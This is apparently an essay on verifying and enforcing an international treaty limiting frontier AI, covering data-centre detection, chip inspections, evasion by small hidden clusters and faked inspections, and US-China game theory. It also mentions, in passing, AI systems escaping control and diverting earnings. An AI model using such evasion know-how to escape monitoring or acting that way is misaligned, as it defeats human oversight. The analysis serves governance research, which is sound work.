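Analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite images, but this equipment is less distinctive at smaller sites. Researchers usually measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It could fit on 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that small have an array of tall cooling towers. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner could use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

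Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that the evidence for that number is thin. It comes from a test in which Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

Electricity records offer an independent check. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a data centre draws a steady load around the clock. A utility can spot a steady load of 10 megawatts, but paper mills and cryptocurrency mines look similar, so inspectors would have to visit. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. An owner who generates power on site leaves no utility record, and a state hiding a data centre is unlikely to hand over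 its utilities' records.

All of these limits are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Whistleblowers can report things that satellites can't show, such as what a building is for and who ordered it. Large data centres need builders, cooling technicians and suppliers as well as researchers, any of whom could come forward. The draft treaty would void confidentiality agreements that prevented them from reporting, and would offer asylum to them and their families. The closest working model is in finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Nobody has tried a scheme like this for hidden AI chips. It would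 work worst for a small site with a few loyal staff. Informing on a project run by one's own government would also be much more dangerous than reporting fraud.

A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The draft would give inspectors access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 visits a year in each member state. However, every visit would need the Executive Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. That is a serious flaw because the treaty's main purpose is to reassure those two countries about each other, and they would still have to rely heavily on their own spies.

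### Checking declared data centres

Once officials know where a data centre is, they can send an inspector to count the chips. The inspector gets the inventory in advance, picks a random sample, and compares serial numbers with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as established and highly effective, but expensive.

In-person inspections can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle equipment to China. The men were accused of replacing the missing equipment with non-working replicas that carried the right serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines run. Video inspections would be cheaper, but an operator might replace the live feed with one generated by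 AI.

Finding out what working chips are doing is much harder. In one fairly simple approach, officials could require slow connections between chips. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run one, so slow connections would leave enough capacity to serve customers but not enough for large-scale training. This protection would weaken if developers learned to train well over slow connections, and both leading companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to do that.

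*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit all data entering or leaving a data centre. A device on the external cables would compute hashes of the traffic, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors would later choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the declared work and check whether the results agreed. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one.

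With this design, neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. But the device has not been built yet, and the team expects a demonstration version to take a few engineers a few months. AI computations are also difficult to reproduce exactly. The device would miss secret work whose results never left by cable, so guards would have to stop people from carrying out hard drives or installing a hidden transmitter.

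Security features built into the chips could eventually replace some of this. Scher and colleagues think that versions able to resist a capable state are two to five years away. Until then, the fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify and keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable enough to solve the problem of declared sites, but the owners would lose all the income those chips could have earned.

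### Why running a model is harder to police than training one

Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train an advanced model, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that someone can then run it on a cluster of only a few chips, far too small for a satellite to reveal. Copies of the model can also work independently in different buildings or countries, whereas the chips in a conventional training run have to exchange data constantly.

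A model planning a cyberattack may use a chip in much the same way as one writing software, which the draft treaty permits. Inspectors would therefore have to know which model was running or what it was doing. They could configure chips to run only approved models, but similar controls on films and music have a poor record. They could also use software to screen customers' requests and the model's replies, as some AI companies already do, but users can disguise what they want. Both methods work only on chips that officials have already found.

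Even a government that had destroyed every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival. Developers make many copies during training, and the weights of the largest public models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

Christiano's growth argument is mainly about running models, since that is how unsafe systems would earn money. Their growth may still be easier to police than a single catastrophic use, because a few hidden chips could be enough to plan an attack but would not earn a noticeable share of the world economy. One per cent of the world's frontier AI chips is about 200,000, which would be difficult to hide in one place. But an unsafe system could use thousands of small sites instead, or rent chips from owners who didn't know what they were running.

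### Checking people and ideas

States would also have to check whether anyone is doing research that the draft treaty forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. Measures for secret projects include whistleblower rewards, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations. Known AI companies would face other measures, such as resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, and AI tools that scan their code and alert inspectors only when something looks suspicious.

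One of the better ideas is to review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A secret group might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If it tried to use a monitored cluster, reviewers would find the new method in its code.

Relatively few people can advance the field, which makes compliance easier to check. Scher says the number is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands. He informally guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls that figure speculative.

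The main difficulty is detecting small experiments. Scher cites a 2025 study which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100s for about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is well under the draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters, so researchers could do a good deal of forbidden work on unmonitored hardware. However, some ideas that look good in small experiments fail at larger scale.

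Scher concedes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for his approach. They would matter more once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but no human experts who might reveal it. He also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. This risk is low for whistleblower schemes but high for monitoring software on researchers' computers. He is unsure how easy it would be to verify research restrictions.

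### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute limit at which a method stops being effective its enforcement breaking point. For satellites, this is roughly the most compute an undetected site could use in a single run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3×10^26 FLOP in a year. If a secret run could last at most a year, satellites alone could enforce only limits above that number.

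Two of the eight proposals would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, a limit that could be checked by satellite on this assumption. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, and states lowered the limit to match, the limit would become too low to check by satellite after about a year. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, this would happen after about eight months. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP is already far too low to check this way. A site with 100 H100s, small enough to fit in a container, could exceed that limit in 117 days.

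After five years of threefold annual improvement, developers would need 243 times less compute for the same capability, or about 4×10^21 FLOP instead of 10^24. With sixfold annual improvement, they would need 7,776 times less, or about 1.3×10^20 FLOP. The table shows how long each of these runs would take on today's chips.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP (now) | 4×10^21 FLOP (five years at threefold) | 1.3×10^20 FLOP (five years at sixfold) |
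|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 69 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 117 days | 12 hours | 22 minutes |
| 16 | 2 years | 3 days | 2 hours |
| 1 | 32 years | 48 days | 36 hours |

The bottom rows ignore practical limits such as the memory on a single chip. Even so, satellites and power records would be useless for finding sites this small. Inspectors couldn't search every building that might contain one chip, and someone working alone has no colleagues who could report them. Scher and colleagues expect sales records to help somewhat in finding clusters of 16 H100s, but don't expect officials ever to register single chips. At the threefold rate, states would have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one H100 to keep the present two-year margin. The lower limit would probably cover many gaming computers.

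Monitors could still track new AI chips from the factory and check the location of chips that support it, and inspectors could still watch declared sites. These methods would help little if ordinary consumer chips became sufficient for unsafe AI, or if enough older chips were already missing.

The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives direct estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but it has little data and describes the method as quite unreliable. The highest rates are very unlikely to last. After five years of 60-fold annual improvement, a single H100 could do in about a second what now takes it 32 years.

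Algorithms might also improve more slowly under a treaty than they have so far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from using more compute, because some of the most important new methods help mainly in large training runs. If so, a ban on large runs would slow efficiency gains as well, and small hidden clusters would benefit less than the table implies. This is probably the best reason to think that chip limits could last. They would still have to be combined with research restrictions, because even if efficiency only doubled each year, after five years 16 undeclared H100s could complete the two-year run in about 23 days.

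## Getting states to join and punishing breaches

Catching a state that breaks an agreement achieves little unless the state then loses more than it gained from the breach. How much it stood to gain depends on how much governments value leading in AI and whether they think anyone could control the systems that would give them the lead. A simple game-theory model with two states helps separate these questions.

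### Temptation and trust

In the game, each state either holds back from building unsafe AI or races to build it. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state that gets them.

| The state | Its rival | Payoff if builders keep control | Payoff if a lone builder loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |
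| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

If builders keep control of their AI, two rival states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains one point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

A treaty can remove the temptation to cheat by adding a penalty. Suppose monitors detect a secret project with probability p, and the penalty reduces the cheat's payoff by F points. A state that cheats while its rival complies can then expect 4 − pF points, which is less than the 3 it gets by complying if pF is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of detection, F has to be more than 2. With a 10% chance, F has to be more than 10, which is over three times the value of mutual restraint. As better algorithms make small hidden clusters more useful, penalties would have to become harsher.

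The most obvious penalty is for the rival to abandon the agreement and race as well. This lowers the cheat's payoff from 4 to 2, so it deters cheating only if p is above one half. It deters even less if the cheat builds a lead before anyone notices.

The best choice changes if both governments think that a state racing alone would lose control of what it built, and so would get 1 instead of 4. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, even without a penalty. But if the rival races, a state still gets 2 from racing and only 1 from holding back, so both may keep racing even though each would prefer that both held back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the difficulty is trust. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 1 + 2q from holding back and 2 − q from racing, so it should hold back if q is more than one third. Inspections would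 still be useful, mainly because they would let a state that is holding back prove it.

The payoff of 2 for mutual racing may be too high. If both racers would lose control, it should arguably be below 1, and then each state would hold back no matter what the other did.

The stag hunt can apply even if governments aren't certain of disaster. If a government that races alone loses control with probability r, racing alone is worth 4 − 3r, which is less than 3 when r is above one third. This assumes that losing control is no worse than falling behind. A government that valued losing control at −100 would hold back if r were above about 1%.

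Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that governments will be much less careful with AI. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.) They write that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

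### The United States and China

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by convincing its rival that racing is dangerous, because it gets the payoff of 4 if it races while the rival holds back. The US and Chinese governments therefore each have a reason to distrust warnings about AI, and both have done so. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media called the warnings of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both governments initially rejected deliberately restricting AI development.

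American officials still mostly talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. In November 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). (His administration calls AI "SI," for super intelligence.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said the United States must stay ahead. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to the American state broadcaster VOA. Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

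China's tone had softened by late September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington and told Trump that the two countries could guard together against the misuse of AI. That promise concerns how people use AI, and would be compatible with developing it as fast as possible.

During that visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Each published its own text. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Neither text commits either government to restrict, test or disclose anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one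 side would tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought cooperation was harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

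Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging testing methods would be modest but useful, since a treaty based on observed behaviour would need both countries to accept the same tests.

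Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

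VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military AI. The leaders could have put it in writing. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The understanding on AI rests on Bessent's account, leaves "major" undefined, and would not stop either country from building anything.

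### Declarations by other governments

Other governments have asked for more. Most of them couldn't build the most advanced AI soon anyway, so they give up less than the United States or China would by promising restraint.

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stubb's office said 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it, though some reports said 22 countries. The backers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders asked companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access to them. They asked governments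 to align their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The institution would also bring governments together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

The call doesn't bind its signatories to do any of this, and it specifies no thresholds. The signatories don't ask for a slowdown either, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Stubb would like the institution to be part of the UN and to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He is open to other arrangements, so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN would run it.

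The Paris Call for AI Security came out of a meeting that French President Macron held, mostly by video, on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers pledged to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to interrupt their operation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

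dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists six states as the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The United States was not among them, although Bessent joined the discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI also signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the official announcement sets no timetable or sanctions. The commitment to build in an off switch is probably the most useful part, because outsiders could check whether a company had done it.

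Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risk, aiming for compatible national approaches rather than one set of rules. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework developed within a year, with independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. Berliner Zeitung calls the summit's closing text a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China.

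The Bridgetown participants discussed measures that could become rewards for joining an agreement. They proposed that countries in a region share pools of AI chips, and Guterres has suggested a fund, starting at about $3 billion, to help poorer countries build up AI skills and equipment. The closing text names no donors. Such rewards might win over many smaller countries, but they would matter little to a government that thinks it could lead the world in AI.

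Talks on autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without human control, suggest how slowly a consensus process can move. After a week in Geneva, countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. This commits them to more talks but not to any limits on the weapons. Any of the 128 countries that have ratified the convention under which the talks take place can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, in the same month that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

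### The developers, and the case against restriction

The companies that build the most capable models have been more open to a slowdown than the US or Chinese government. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo reported. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good, if it were possible. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) noted that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down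 now. In September, Anthropic's Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face told the UN Security Council that countries should cooperate on testing standards and incident reports.

None of these statements obliges a company to stop, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. A sceptic could add that market leaders benefit from rules that hold back their rivals. That seems a less likely motive for 1,200 people who work for competing companies, although many of them presumably own shares. Amodei thinks regulation needs cooperation between the United States and China, but also that China must be kept from becoming the dominant AI power.

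Wang gave a similar warning in an essay on 22 November. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, and wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path". Neither his essay nor Ansari's appeal to Congress changes what Meta or any other company may do.

States have good reasons to resist restriction. A strict limit on training would mean losing medical, scientific and economic benefits, and inspections could leak trade and military secrets. Countries with little AI also worry that richer ones will use safety rules to keep them behind. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. These objections are strongest against a low cap on training compute and much weaker against a rule that developers must test models before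 release.

Bessent says that cyberattacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is a good reason not to stop alone, because in both versions of the game racing is the best reply to a rival that races. It is a weaker reason to refuse a joint stop, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about American models. The argument is somewhat stronger if cheating is hard to detect, since a state that complied would have to defend itself against models more advanced than its own.

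Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a hands-off strategy, which would put no limits on developers, chips or models. Its supporters argue that controls on chips would concentrate power and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the strategy neither credible nor coherent, because they think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

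### Chips, markets and sanctions

The 2026 declarations contain no penalties, so a binding agreement would have to add some. The mildest would be to stop selling a state the chips it needs. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The most advanced chip China can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence.

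A penalty deters only if a state can avoid it by behaving well. China loses access to the best chips whether or not it restrains its AI developers, so Washington has little left to threaten it with. Washington could instead offer better chips in return for verified restraint, but it would then give up part of the lead it wants to keep. The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own, and that they were probably many years behind. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off American companies from chips and chip-making machines, but it is hard to imagine either doing so.

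Excluding companies from markets could work without American or Chinese consent. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI company leaders had signed by then. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) goes further, calling for every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Mottley wants buyers like Barbados to be able to insist on an off switch for the AI they buy.

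Trade measures of this kind helped attract members to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. They would probably work best on commercial developers, which need foreign customers, but would do little about AI that a government or company kept for its own use.

Wider sanctions could block a state's banks, trade or foreign reserves. They would hurt more than a ban on AI sales, but would also hurt the countries imposing them. At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Bessent says he wants to reduce American dependence on China without cutting ties. A government that has just expanded trade may hesitate to threaten it over a suspicious data center. If other countries doubt that it would carry out the threat, the penalty will deter them less, just as it would if they thought they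 were unlikely to be caught.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will turn to sabotage whether or not anyone signs a treaty. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They also oppose a crash programme by the US government to build superintelligence, since they don't expect China to wait for the outcome. A state that built a superintelligence could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so the other states have a reason to disable the project first.

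Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state would begin with espionage. It could then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

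In the game, sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone. The threat depends on both finding the project and disabling it. If spies found it half the time and saboteurs disabled it in 60% of those cases, the chance of punishment would be 30%, and the damage would have to exceed 3.3 points to deter a state that expected to keep control.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building data centres underground to protect them would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that rivals could attack during construction, and that insiders and hackers could still get in. They suggest that states agree not to fortify data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

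Another objection is that a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies is easy, because an unpatched flaw in their staff's phones or messaging software would be enough. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. This reply is fairly convincing for the large companies known today, but less so for a secret government project, whose staff might not use ordinary phones at work. Koopmanschap and Barten also couldn't rule out hidden sites with tens of thousands of advanced chips.

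Even a visible project can be hard to judge. Anthropic said in June that it had internal evidence of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can train its successors. Hendrycks and colleagues think a fully autonomous version of this process could lead to superintelligence, and that rivals would therefore want to stop it. Officials in Beijing would have to decide how much human involvement makes the process tolerable, and officials in Washington might not know what Beijing had decided.

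The risk of escalation is probably the most serious objection to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their readiness to sabotage widely known and to agree on what each step would mean, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberattacks, so that states are less tempted to use missiles.

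The advice to use covert attacks conflicts with deterrence. The rationale for it is that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easy to hide. But a government that blames a failed run on bad luck hasn't learned that racing brings punishment, and one that wrongly blames its rival may retaliate for something that never happened. The new channel between Washington and Beijing might help with false alarms, for example by letting one side explain that an escaped AI agent was an accident, but neither side is likely to use it to admit to sabotage.

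Sabotage also works best when there are few targets. If better algorithms let developers build superintelligence on many small clusters, rivals would have to find and disable all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect data centres and report only whether the centres followed the rules, which would help when development needs fewer chips or less centralisation. They call the idea speculative, and it doesn't solve the problem of hidden clusters, because AI inspectors also have to be given access.

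MAIM would do little about the growth that worried Christiano. It is aimed at bids for superintelligence, and rivals are supposed to spare data centres that only serve consumers. A moderately unsafe model that earned money for its users and diverted some of it might never give a foreign government enough reason to risk a confrontation.

### Force and the Security Council

An attack on another country's data centre would usually be illegal. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and some governments claim that it also covers an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, however dangerous the result might be. A state that bombed a data centre would have to argue that the threat was imminent, and its rival could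 use the same argument to justify attacking it.

The legal status of sabotage is less clear. Many governments accept that a cyberattack can count as force if it does the kind of damage a bomb would, so an attack that wrecked a power plant might qualify. Secretly corrupting a training run probably would not, although it could still violate the target's sovereignty.

The UN Security Council can authorise action that states may not take on their own. It first decides, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, whether there is a threat to international peace. If there is, Article 41 allows it to order all UN members to cut economic relations with the state responsible, and Article 42 allows it to authorise military action if it considers non-military measures inadequate. Nothing in the Charter would prevent it from treating an unsafe AI project as a threat to peace.

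Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto penalties against itself. It can also protect an ally. The Council might therefore punish a small holdout that all five wanted to stop, but it could not punish the United States or China. An inspection agency inside the UN, as Stubb would prefer, would face the same vetoes if it relied on the Council to enforce its findings.

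States could avoid the veto by agreeing to penalties in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off switches, which would let several states shut down a dangerous project together. If a government had consented to the switch, using it under the agreed terms would require no claim of self-defence or vote in the Council. But the government would have to trust its rivals not to use the switch just because its AI companies were winning.

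## Arms control and product bans as precedents

Christiano's Arbital essay names only one precedent, nuclear disarmament. Governments have also given up chemical weapons, biological weapons and a profitable family of refrigerants, and most have given up the option of building nuclear weapons. These differed greatly in value to the states that gave them up, so they offer a rough test of his view that states can handle a small efficiency gap but not a large one.

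| Agreement | What it restricts | Value to those giving it up | How breaches came to light | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946, never adopted) | Dangerous nuclear work by anyone but an international authority | Decisive | No test | The Soviet Union built its own bomb |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Nuclear weapons in all but five states | High for some, lower for states with a nuclear-armed ally | Samples, spies, a lost war | Three built weapons and kept them |
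| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Biological weapons | Doubtful | A defector | Almost no penalty |
| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Chemicals that destroy ozone | Modest, given substitutes | Air samples | Trade bans, until every state joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Chemical weapons | Low for well-armed states | Attacks, and searches after a regime fell | Limits on buying some chemicals |

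### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes a report for the State Department that found "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied on inspection alone. The report proposed an international authority, which would own and control all uranium and thorium mining, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version that June.

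Baruch's speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security. It would run the plants that made bomb material and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Others would need its licence for safer work, such as running research reactors. The authority's monopoly on dangerous work would have made inspection easier, because any dangerous plant in other hands would be a breach, whatever its owner intended. MAGIC, the proposed global AI laboratory, would have the same advantage.

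Baruch warned that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of these plants. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control and punishment was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order in his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six months, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week. The veto would stay. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, since Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to the authority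 while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

The two positions later moved somewhat closer. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. At the end of December, the Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

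Critics said the plan would create an international trust dominated by the United States, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. Even friendly governments, including Britain and Canada, disliked American inflexibility over the veto, according to Time's *The Inflexibles*. A more generous offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that he knew President Truman wouldn't either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. This strongly supports Christiano's view, since neither government would forgo so large an advantage.

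### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons for now, and all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

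*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. The United States and China have not yet reached a similar understanding about AI.

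The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991. But some members, such as West Germany and Japan, gave up less than it seems because they could rely on American protection.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests, but lifted most of them within a few years. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their usual ban on civilian nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. A country that refuses to join can apparently outlast the penalties if it is large enough, or useful enough as an ally.

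Iraq was a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material in the 1980s. At the same time, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings, some of which were at the same research centre as the declared material. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The opposite mistake was made in 2003. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but two weeks later the United States and its allies invaded over alleged weapons programmes and found no active ones.

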